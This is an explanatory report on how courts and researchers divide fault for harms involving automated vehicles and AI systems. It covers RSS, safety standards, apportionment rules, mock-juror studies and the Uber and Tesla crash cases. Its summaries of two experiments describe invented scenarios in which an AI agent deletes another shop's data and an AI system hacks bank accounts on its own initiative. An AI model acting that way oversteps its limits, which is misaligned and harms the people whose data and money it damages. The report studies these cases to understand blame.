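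Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can miss a collision that happens before the cars stop, because it compares only their stopping positions. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the leader can brake at only 4 m/s² while the follower brakes at 8 m/s² after a one-second delay. The follower would stop in 45 m and the leader in 50 m, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the gap shrinks by 4 m before the follower has slowed to the leader's speed, so the follower will hit the leader if it starts less than 4 m behind. The original proof did not cover this case because it assumed that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Koopman and colleagues added a correction.

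Always assuming the worst conditions would force the car to leave impractically long gaps. If the follower could brake at only 1 m/s² on an icy road while the leader had enough grip to brake at 8 m/s², the formula would require a gap of 195 m. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing road conditions into many narrow sets and proving safety separately for each. A car could then leave a short gap on a dry, flat road and a long one on an icy hill. The remaining risk is that the car misjudges which conditions it is in.

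### What the standards require

RSS has influenced at least two formal standards. According to Mobileye, the China ITS Industry Alliance based a 2019 standard on RSS that defines minimum safe distances, dangerous situations and proper responses. IEEE (2022), an international association of engineers, published the second standard, IEEE 2846, in April 2022 and amended it in 2025. Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* reports that the working group drew on RSS among other research, and that about 30 member organizations adopted the standard. Weast, the Intel engineer who worked on the critique with Koopman, described it as "a minimum bar and baseline" for governments.

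IEEE 2846 is much more modest than RSS. It lists the minimum that a car's safety model must assume about how other road users might foreseeably move. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that regulators or manufacturers still have to refine these assumptions. IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the working group's page, states that the standard does not guarantee that the overall system is safe.

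*Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) points out that IEEE 2846 does not specify how the car should behave or how to test whether it complies. A company could therefore meet the standard and still sell a car that often surprises the drivers behind it. To apply Talley's model, a court would need a list of situations a car must handle, and the standard cannot supply one.

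Li and colleagues also show that a common test would not be enough to make different companies' cars safe together. Two cars may each be safe with a regulator's reference vehicle but unsafe with each other, just as two people who each live within a mile of the same shop may live two miles apart. Rules like RSS avoid this problem by specifying how every vehicle should behave, but Li and colleagues consider them less suitable for existing road users, such as human drivers.

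### Tests of predictability and caution

Two research projects from 2026 try to measure behavior that a rule based on blame can miss. The main safety standard for vehicle electronics assumes that a human driver can step in. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a rating of how well other people can anticipate a driverless vehicle's movements. The rating has four parts: whether the vehicle moves as people would expect in that setting, how early people can tell what it will do, whether its signals match its movements, and how often it makes unexplained abrupt movements. The overall rating is the worst of the four results.

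The proposal counts an abrupt movement each time the vehicle's acceleration changes faster than a set limit and neither the scene nor later checks explain it. A phantom stop would count, but braking for a hidden pedestrian would not, so the delivery robot's stop would be excused if something was behind the hedge. Its score for clear intentions could still be lower, because that score compares when the robot's next move becomes clear with when the cyclist has to commit to a response. Shinde and colleagues leave the thresholds to be set separately for each type of road situation and road user, so a developer's score would depend heavily on who set them.

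In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan argue that an assessment must cover the dangers a car creates, such as hard braking that leads to a rear-end collision, as well as those it reacts to. In *Part II*, they tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program that may be less capable than commercial systems such as Waymo's. It passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills.

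These tests grade behavior on a five-step scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative, but only collisions determine whether the software passes. When another vehicle cut in, the software overreacted in 81% of cases and still passed. The cut-in test models only the automated car and the vehicle that cuts in, so it cannot show whether the overreaction would have caused a crash involving vehicles behind the automated car.

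A separate test runs the software in simulated city traffic, where other vehicles can hit it, and counts all crashes regardless of fault. The software had about three crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Some happened in roundabouts because the software had the right of way and did not yield to aggressive merging drivers. Traffic law would probably blame those drivers, but the crashes still counted against the software. A developer could improve the software's score by making it brake more gently or yield, even if that did not change who was at fault.

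The test depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are. Liu and colleagues checked their simulator against five years of Michigan crash data and found that it produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00. But those crashes were overwhelmingly between human drivers. A simulator that is accurate for familiar driving may still fail to predict how people react to a car that does something they have never seen, which is the problem Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described in 2017.

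## Dividing fault among several parties

Under RSS, whichever driver failed to respond properly is responsible for a collision. Courts can divide responsibility more finely, which lawyers call apportionment. When several parties were careless, a jury usually assigns each a percentage of the fault, and the judge applies state law to turn the percentages into payments. In 2025, for example, a Florida jury put about a third of the fault for a fatal crash on Tesla and the rest on the driver.

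### One loss under several rules

Suppose a driverless car stops suddenly in a traffic lane for an obstacle that does not exist. A speeding motorist swerves around it and hits a cyclist who is riding without lights. The cyclist's losses total $100,000. The jury also finds the car's developer careless, because its engineers had ignored reports of phantom braking, and assigns 15% of the fault to the cyclist, 60% to the motorist and 25% to the developer.

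State law determines how the cyclist's own fault affects the award. Under comparative fault, the award falls by 15%, to $85,000. Under contributory negligence, a harsher rule that Maryland's highest court applied in a 2013 case, a victim with any fault gets nothing. Many states compromise. With a 50% bar, victims who were at least half to blame get nothing. With a 51% bar, victims get nothing if they were at least 51% to blame, but one who was exactly half to blame still recovers half the loss. Neither bar affects a cyclist with 15% of the fault.

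State law also determines what each defendant owes. Under several liability, the motorist owes $60,000 and the developer $25,000, and neither has to pay the other's share. Under joint and several liability, the cyclist may collect the whole $85,000 from either defendant, and whoever pays can then claim a contribution from the other. Some states, such as Texas, apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with more than half the fault.

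Other states reallocate the share of a defendant who cannot pay. They usually do so in proportion to the remaining parties' fault, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026). In the 1983 California case *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, the two solvent defendants had 10% and 40% of the fault, and reallocation raised their shares to 20% and 80%. If the motorist in the example had no money, the cyclist and the developer would divide the missing $60,000 in the ratio 15 to 25, so the cyclist would recover $22,500 less and the developer would pay $37,500 more.

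| Rules | Motorist pays | Developer pays | Cyclist receives | Cyclist receives if the motorist has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fault, several liability | $60,000 | $25,000 | $85,000 | $25,000 |
| The same, with a 50% or 51% bar | $60,000 | $25,000 | $85,000 | $25,000 |
| Comparative fault, joint and several liability | $60,000 | $25,000 | $85,000 | $85,000 |
| Comparative fault, joint and several liability only above 50% | $60,000 | $25,000 | $85,000 | $25,000 |
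| Comparative fault, several liability with reallocation | $60,000 | $25,000 | $85,000 | $62,500 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the last column, the developer pays all the money, so joint and several liability makes a party with a quarter of the fault pay for nearly the whole loss. Defenders of this rule can answer that somebody has to bear the motorist's share, and that the developer was more at fault than the cyclist.

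The choice of rule also affects how much the developer would gain from safer cars. If half of all such motorists had no money, the developer would pay an average of $55,000 per crash under joint and several liability, compared with $25,000 under several liability.

But joint and several liability also makes a finding of no fault much more valuable. When the motorist has no money, a developer with 25% of the fault pays $85,000. If the jury moved 24 of those points to the motorist, the developer would still pay $85,000, but if it moved all 25, the developer would pay nothing. A developer that expects its co-defendants to be poor will therefore want to avoid any share of the fault. It can do that by fixing the phantom braking, or by taking just enough care to be found blameless without fixing it.

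### Dividing by causal contribution

A jury's percentages reflect both how badly each party behaved and how much its conduct contributed to the harm. Some economists have tried to measure the contribution separately. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory. The method adds the parties one at a time, in every possible order, and assigns each party the extra harm that appears when it joins. A party's share is the average of these amounts over all the orders.

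Suppose that in the delivery example, the robot's hard stop and the cyclist's close riding together cause the pedestrian $60,000 of harm, and neither would have caused any alone. A doctor then treats the injury carelessly, which adds $40,000 of harm that the doctor could not have done without the accident. The table shows the charges in thousands of dollars.

| Order of joining | Robot | Cyclist | Doctor |
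|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, cyclist, doctor | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Robot, doctor, cyclist | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Cyclist, robot, doctor | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Cyclist, doctor, robot | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Doctor, robot, cyclist | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Doctor, cyclist, robot | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 43.3 | 43.3 | 13.3 |

A shortcut for chains like this one is to divide each part of the harm equally among the parties whose acts were necessary for it. The $60,000 injury required acts by both the robot's developer and the cyclist, so each bears $30,000. The extra $40,000 required acts by all three parties, so each bears about $13,300.

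Ferey and Dehez prove that, for harms that happen in sequence, only one way of dividing the whole loss meets two further conditions. First, a party whose act does no immediate harm must pay the same as the next party in the chain, which is why the robot's developer and the cyclist have equal shares. Second, no party's payment may depend on how much harm was done before that party became involved. Splitting the loss into three equal parts fails the second condition, because the doctor would pay more if the original injury had been worse.

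Judges can adjust these shares by giving more weight to the parties who behaved worse. Ferey and Dehez find this reasoning in an English appeal, *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). A bank employee whose leg was weak from childhood polio tripped on the bank's badly kept forecourt, and a hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the harm from the amputation at £112,008. The bank had to pay the first sum in full. The court held the hospital trust 75% responsible for the amputation and the bank 25%, because the bank's carelessness had led to her needing medical care.

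The bank's total was therefore £81,947. With equal weights it would have been £109,949. The American Law Institute recommends the same procedure, in which the court first separates the harm by cause and then divides each part according to responsibility.

The weights can also reduce a party's share to nothing. The robot's stop was lawful, so a court that weights the parties by fault gives its developer a weight of zero. Because the stop did no harm by itself, the developer pays nothing. If the cyclist and the doctor have equal weights, the cyclist pays $80,000 and the doctor $20,000. Together they now cover the developer's earlier share of $43,300, although the robot contributed as much to the injury as before.

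In practice, a negligence claim against the developer would fail before the court divided liability, so a court could use the unweighted shares only under strict liability.

Even a causal share gives the developer only part of the incentive it would have if it faced the whole loss. Ferey and Dehez acknowledge that good incentives may require the parties to pay more in total than the victim lost. The robot's stop and the cyclist's riding were each necessary for any of the harm to occur. For each party to face all the harm it could have prevented, the developer and the cyclist would each have to pay $100,000 and the doctor $40,000, a total of $240,000 for a $100,000 loss.

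*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* is more favorable, finding that the Shapley value gives injurers the right incentives, essentially because the victim receives full compensation. This is plausible if courts can recognize every careless act, because a single careless party then bears the whole loss when everyone else takes proper care. The Shapley value does not encourage the kinds of care that courts never check.

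Another objection is that parties who contribute more to a task may also get more of the blame, as *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) points out. For example, software that drives a whole journey plays some part in every accident on the way. Dividing only the harm that occurred gives the software no credit for the accidents it prevented.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

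The "but for" test fails when there were more causes than were needed to produce the harm. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses two campers who each carelessly let a fire escape. The fires merge and destroy a lodge, which either fire alone would have destroyed. Each camper can truthfully say the lodge would have burned down anyway, so a strict "but for" test would excuse both. Under the Shapley value, each is liable for half the damage.

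*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposes a different measure, based on how many other facts would have to change before the outcome depended on one party's act. If that number is k, the party's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). When a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six winning voters could have changed the result alone, so each has a degree of 1. When the candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other people would have to change their votes before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

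Each camper has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, the same as the Shapley share, but the two measures often differ. Suppose three people push a parked car over a cliff when any two of them could have done it. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 but a Shapley share of only 1/3. The developer of the delivery robot and the cyclist each have a degree of 1 for the pedestrian's original injury, because either could have prevented it alone. These degrees do not have to add up to one, so a court could not use them directly to divide an award. They are more useful for showing how close a party came to being able to prevent the harm alone.

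Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility that a party should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman who fired the live bullet is fully responsible for the death and the others are not responsible at all, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A court may also ask what a party ought to have known. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's well-documented side effect has no blame if judged by what the doctor knew, but a good deal if judged by what the doctor should have known.

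A developer's degree of blame depends heavily on which act the court examines. On the figures used earlier, each robot makes about 73 unexplained hard stops and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an injury in a year. The developer's degree of blame for any single stop is therefore about 1 in 73,000. But the developer also chose the braking software for 5,000 robots, which together cause about five injuries a year. Its degree of blame, through that choice, for at least one person getting hurt this year is close to 1. A lawsuit over one accident draws attention to the stop, although the developer could have made a different decision about the software.

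Chockler and Halpern's measure leaves out a party's intentions and alternatives. A high degree of blame therefore does not show that the developer should have chosen other software, because gentler braking might have hurt more people. A court would still need something like the Hand formula to decide whether the developer should have chosen differently.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose connecting a system's behavior to the people behind it by graphing the causal links between developers, companies that adapt the system, deployers, users and the AI systems themselves. A court would then treat the system's design as evidence about the people who made it, using its safety features, for instance, as a proxy for the care they took. This could help a court notice the choice of software behind a single hard stop, but the court would still have to decide how much weight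 to give that choice.

### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, approved on May 14, 2026, replaces the state's earlier AI Act and addresses how developers and deployers should share fault. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 and applies to decisions made from that date. It covers software that processes personal data and materially influences important decisions about people in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and government services.

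The provision on fault is narrower still, because it applies only to lawsuits for unlawful discrimination under state law. The court must divide fault between developers and deployers according to their "relative fault", but the act does not explain how to measure this. The act also does not create joint and several liability or let the companies shift part of the fault to the plaintiff, except where existing law already does.

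Suppose a landlord uses a developer's screening software, which unlawfully scores some applicants lower because of their race. If the damages are $100,000 and the court puts 30% of the fault on the developer, the developer's share is $30,000 and the landlord's is $70,000.

A developer is liable under this provision only if the deployer used the software in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. The list is broad, so a developer that advertises wider uses cannot rely on a cautious manual to avoid liability. But the provision gives a developer little reason to prevent a misuse it never encouraged, even one it can see recurring and could easily stop. The developer may still be liable under other laws, which the act leaves in place.

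The act also generally voids contract terms that make the landlord pay for the developer's own part in the discrimination, though either company may buy insurance. The British taskforce described earlier expects companies to allocate most AI liability by contract. But if a developer can use its bargaining power to pass its share to every customer, the court's division of fault will have little effect on how it builds the software. Colorado's ban keeps at least some of the cost with the company that could have prevented the harm.

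### Where jurors put the software's share

A jury cannot assign fault to an AI system, so verdicts do not show whether jurors blame it or whom they blame instead. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 American adults on Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They registered their hypotheses before recruiting anyone.

The participants first learned a simplified legal definition of fault. An act counted only if a careful party would not have done it, if the harm would probably not have happened without it, and if harm of that kind was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four invented cases, in all of which the victim lost $100,000:

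- A scammer fakes a kidnapping with a cloned voice recording that a fan had made of an online celebrity.
- A man with a kidney condition ignores an AI system's warning to see a doctor, follows its diet along with a friend's advice to fast, and ends up in the hospital.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI tool, which later reproduces long passages for strangers.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix a slow website, and it deletes a neighboring shop's data from the server they share.

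Each case had a victim, a user and a company that had both developed and deployed the AI system. Several parties could plausibly share the fault. In the data-loss case, the shop's owner had ignored two emails recommending backups, the restaurant owner had not mentioned the shop's data, and the company could easily have made the agent ask before deleting files.

In the first phase, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. In the second, they learned that the AI system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, so they divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned some of the rules of apportionment and divided the fault a final time, while a calculator showed how much each party would pay.

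Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check in both cases, 69 (36%) put some fault on the AI system at least once. When each case is counted separately, participants blamed it in 97 of 389 answers (25%). They did so in 40% of answers about the novel and 37% about the lost data, but in only 16% about the fake kidnapping and 10% about the diet. Nguyen and colleagues wrote the last two cases so that the company did not contribute to the harm.

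Participants had different ideas of what it meant for the software to be at fault. One gave the agent that deleted the shop's data 65% of the fault and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because the company had not been directly involved. Another gave the agent 35% but noted that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. Participants who thought the AI systems they used had more of a mind were at most slightly more likely to blame the system in the case.

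The second phase shows where this blame went. In the case of the leaked novel, three participants started with identical answers and ended with very different ones.

| Division of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants, phase one | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, phase two | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B, phase two | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
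| Participant C, phase two | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave the company all of the AI system's 15%. Participant B scaled up the other three shares in proportion. Participant C assigned more fault to the victim and the user, and the company's share fell. Under comparative fault and several liability, the company would pay $55,000 on Participant A's figures and $30,000 on Participant C's.

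Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI system's share goes to the victim or the user. If the company ought to take the whole share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 records (73%). It went to the victim alone in 23 records, to the user alone in 31 and to both in 17. If proportional scaling like Participant B's is acceptable, blame leaked in 26 of 95 records, or 27%. (Two participants had put all the fault on the AI system, which left nothing to scale up.)

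The 73% figure depends on the view that a company should answer for everything its software does. Employment law offers a precedent for this. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total made the employer jointly and severally liable under the state's 60% threshold. No such rule yet covers software, as Burges Salmon pointed out for English law.

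The 27% figure is better evidence that some jurors would rather blame a person than the company, but it may include people who had changed their minds for other reasons. No comparison group reconsidered its answers with the AI system still on the list, so the results don't show how much of the change came from removing the system. Some participants moved blame the other way. One explained that if a machine cannot be accountable, its creator should bear the burden.

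### Other experiments on blame

People's views of an AI system's part in a harm depend on how much the system decided for itself. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about an AI system that hacked bank accounts to make money. In one version, the user told the system to hack the accounts. In another, the user asked only for money and the system chose the method. In a third, the system chose both the goal and the method after talking with the user. About 160 people rated the AI system and the user separately, on scales from 0 to 100.

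| Who decided | AI system as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI system | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI system the method | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI system chose both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants blamed the AI system more than the user when the system chose the method, but their ratings barely changed when it also chose the goal. In that last version, the user had not asked for money but still received a blame rating of 49. This fits the leakage that Nguyen and colleagues found, since many people seem ready to blame a user for what the software decided.

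When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave the instructions and the human did the hacking, participants judged the human to be the greater cause, even where the human did exactly what the AI system had done in the original version. When they added the developer to the story in another experiment, participants saw the developer as a major cause and lowered the user's rating, but not the AI system's. If jurors react the same way, they may assign more of the blame to a user who is sued alone than to one who is sued alongside the developer.

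These ratings are not percentages of legal fault. The scores did not have to add up to 100, the participants had no training in the legal tests, and the AI system had committed an obvious crime. It is not surprising that the participants blamed the system more readily than the mock jurors did.

Older experiments were often about cars. Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when a human and an automated driver shared control and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less. Franklin and colleagues (2021) found the opposite in a different set of driving situations, where people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. Both experiments predate the general use of generative AI. Carro and Lagnado cite later work with similarly mixed results, including a study of health care in which people judged humans and AI systems much alike. People do not seem to favor or blame machines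 consistently enough for that tendency to predict a verdict.

### Whether jurors adjust their verdicts to the rules

Jurors who know the rules could choose their percentages to get the payment they want. Under a 50% bar, reducing the victim's share from 50% to 49% raises the award on a $100,000 loss from nothing to $51,000. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of real verdicts by Best and Donohue (2012), which found that juries in states with a 51% bar were less likely to assign the victim more than half of the fault than juries in states with no bar. But those states may differ in other ways, so the bar may not be the reason.

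The third phase of the mock-juror experiment tested this directly. A random third of the participants learned about comparative fault and several liability, which have no thresholds. Each of the others learned about one rule with a threshold: contributory negligence, the 50% bar, ordinary joint and several liability, or joint and several liability that starts at 51%.

Few answers crossed a threshold, with 10 crossings in the 258 records where participants had learned about one and 3 in the 131 comparison records. Nine of the 10 changes helped the victim. Across all four rules, learning about a threshold made participants 3.9 percentage points more likely to give a final answer on the victim's side of it (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). No single rule had a statistically significant effect.

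Some of the changes still look deliberate. One participant cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, assuming that the company had assured the user that uploads were safe, though the case did not mention this. None of the participants who explained their new figures mentioned the rule or the money.

The experiment probably understates how much real jurors might adjust their fault percentages to change the outcome. Participants did not know whether the user could pay, so those who had learned about joint and several liability had no special reason to assign fault to the company. Many answers were also too far from a threshold for a small change to matter. For contributory negligence, only 23% of records put between 1% and 20% of the fault on the victim, the range in which Nguyen and colleagues expected jurors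 to be tempted to change their answers. The team also reminded participants of their earlier answers, which may have encouraged them to be consistent.

The participants also differed from a real jury. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and they worked alone from short written descriptions, with no lawyers to argue over the evidence and no other jurors to persuade them. The cases treated the developer and deployer as one company. Nguyen and colleagues justify this by saying the two can settle their shares by contract, but Colorado's new law partly forbids that in discrimination cases.

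Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for parties who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. Nevada and Oregon already apply it, as an exception, to some kinds of pollution, and the European Union's new product liability directive applies it when several companies are liable for the same damage. The proposal would help a victim when blame shifts to a user who has no money, because the victim could collect from the company instead, but it would not help when blame shifts to the victim.

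The researchers also infer that jurors are unlikely to invent fault by the company just to make sure the victim gets paid. Their evidence is thin. The estimated effect of joint and several liability was only 0.6 percentage points, but the confidence interval reached 7.5, and participants did not know whether the user could pay.

The proposal also requires the jury to find the company at least slightly at fault. If the jury blames the agent for deleting the files but finds no separate fault in the company that built it, the victim would have a claim only against the restaurant owner.

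## People assigned to supervise an automated system

A person who supervises an automated system has to watch it and step in when it goes wrong. A traffic code, an employment contract or an owner's manual usually spells out the duty to step in, so the victim mainly has to show that the supervisor was not watching. That is usually easier than proving that an engineer was careless.

The duty is also hard to perform. A supervisor may have a second or two to take over, often without knowing what the software has detected. Because the software handles the routine work, the supervisor gets little practice yet has to deal with the hardest cases. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) adds that people find it harder to stay attentive as a system improves and needs them less often.

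### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame an operator who had only limited control over an automated system. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's airspeed, and the autopilot switched itself off. One of the pilots then pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The plane's software normally prevents this, but that protection had switched off when the speed readings became unreliable. The stall warning was also confusing, because it stopped when the measured speed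 became very low and came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the water less than five minutes after the autopilot switched off.

"Pilot error" accurately describes part of this, but French investigators found that the pilots had never trained to fly the plane by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The airline and the manufacturer had years to prepare for a failure that the pilots had to understand within minutes.

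Elish's concept helps explain why operators get blamed, but it doesn't show how much blame they deserve, because someone with little control over a system can still be careless.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel as the safety driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

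| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switched several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software recognized that a collision was likely and began a one-second pause before acting |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up at the road |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, the car sounded an alert and it began to slow down |
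| 0.02 | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

The car was traveling at about 44 mph when it first detected Herzberg, roughly 360 feet away. Very hard braking would have stopped it in about 80 feet. But Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

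Uber had added the one-second pause to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms and surprising the driver behind. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, so the two systems would not interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber relied on Vasquez to do the emergency braking, and its system gave her a fifth of a second's warning.

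Vasquez was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about a third of the driving time. The NTSB named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its safety drivers poorly and done too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and managers rarely reviewed the recordings from inside the cars. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

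The legal outcomes were much less balanced. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez is a less sympathetic example of a moral crumple zone than the Air France pilots, because she chose to watch a show. An attentive driver could probably have stopped. But Uber could also have prevented the death cheaply, for example by reviewing the cabin recordings and dismissing drivers who used their phones. A criminal court does not divide fault into percentages, and a private settlement produces no finding of fault, so Vasquez was the only party a court recorded as responsible.

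### Benavides v. Tesla: the crash

A civil jury can divide the fault, as one did in a case about a private car. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. The system would not go faster than 45 mph on that road, so McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

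The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked car. It did not brake or sound an alert, though a visual alert appeared when Autopilot shut down 1.65 seconds before the crash. Tesla and the plaintiffs disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off the automatic braking.

McGee admitted that watching the road was his job and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at 62 mph. But he also testified that he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. Judge Beth Bloom relied partly on this testimony when she ruled that his carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

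Nobody disputed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. The comparison looks different over the previous three months, when the car recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, which suspended his use of Autopilot. McGee often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla recorded all of this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. According to the owner's manual, Autopilot's steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software allowed drivers to use it on county roads like this one.

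Tesla could see that drivers using Autopilot repeatedly failed to pay attention. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, later concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and that its name and ease of use encouraged them to trust it.

Tesla's best argument is about causation. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that disabling Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. One of them, Mary Cummings, thought the stricter lockout Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have prevented the crash, because McGee would have lost access to Autopilot that day. Her view is plausible, since a driver who has to steer may be slower to bend down for a phone, but nobody can test it.

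### The verdict

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued Angulo's losses at $70 million. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, it valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million. Tesla owed 33% of each amount, or about $42.6 million in total. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had settled separately.

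The punitive damages raise Tesla's payment from a third of the $129 million loss to nearly twice the loss. If Tesla paid only a third, it would have reason to take only those precautions that prevent harm worth at least three times their cost. But a company's incentive also depends on how often it expects to lose. If victims of similar crashes recovered nothing in the other cases, about 53% of cases would have to end like this one for Tesla's average payment to match the average loss. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla had previously won two trials over alleged design flaws and settled at least four other cases.

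McGee's share of the loss would be about $86 million. Few drivers could pay that, so assigning a larger percentage to the driver would have reduced Tesla's incentive without adding much to McGee's.

### The missing crash data

The plaintiffs nearly went to trial without the best evidence of what the car had detected. After a crash, a Tesla normally sends the company a package of data called a snapshot. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it had never received one from McGee's car. In 2024 they obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and proof that the car had sent it to Tesla right after the crash.

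Tesla then admitted that it had the data all along and called its failure to find it an honest mistake. The plaintiffs accused it of hiding and trying to destroy evidence. In the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent but that there was not enough evidence of intent. She refused to enter judgment against Tesla or to treat the defect as proved, because the plaintiffs had the data three months before trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data.

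The jury heard about the dispute, and a Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted its copy of the data. Both sides said the data supported their case. In a video made from the snapshot, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. The plaintiffs said the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away.

Very hard braking from 62 mph takes about 160 feet. If the car first detected the Tahoe at 170 feet, an alert would have come too late for McGee to stop, though immediate automatic braking might just have worked. If the car detected it at 350 feet, an alert would have given him about two seconds to react. An attentive driver had plenty of time in either case, so Tesla's lawyer could call the data helpful to the company.

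### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

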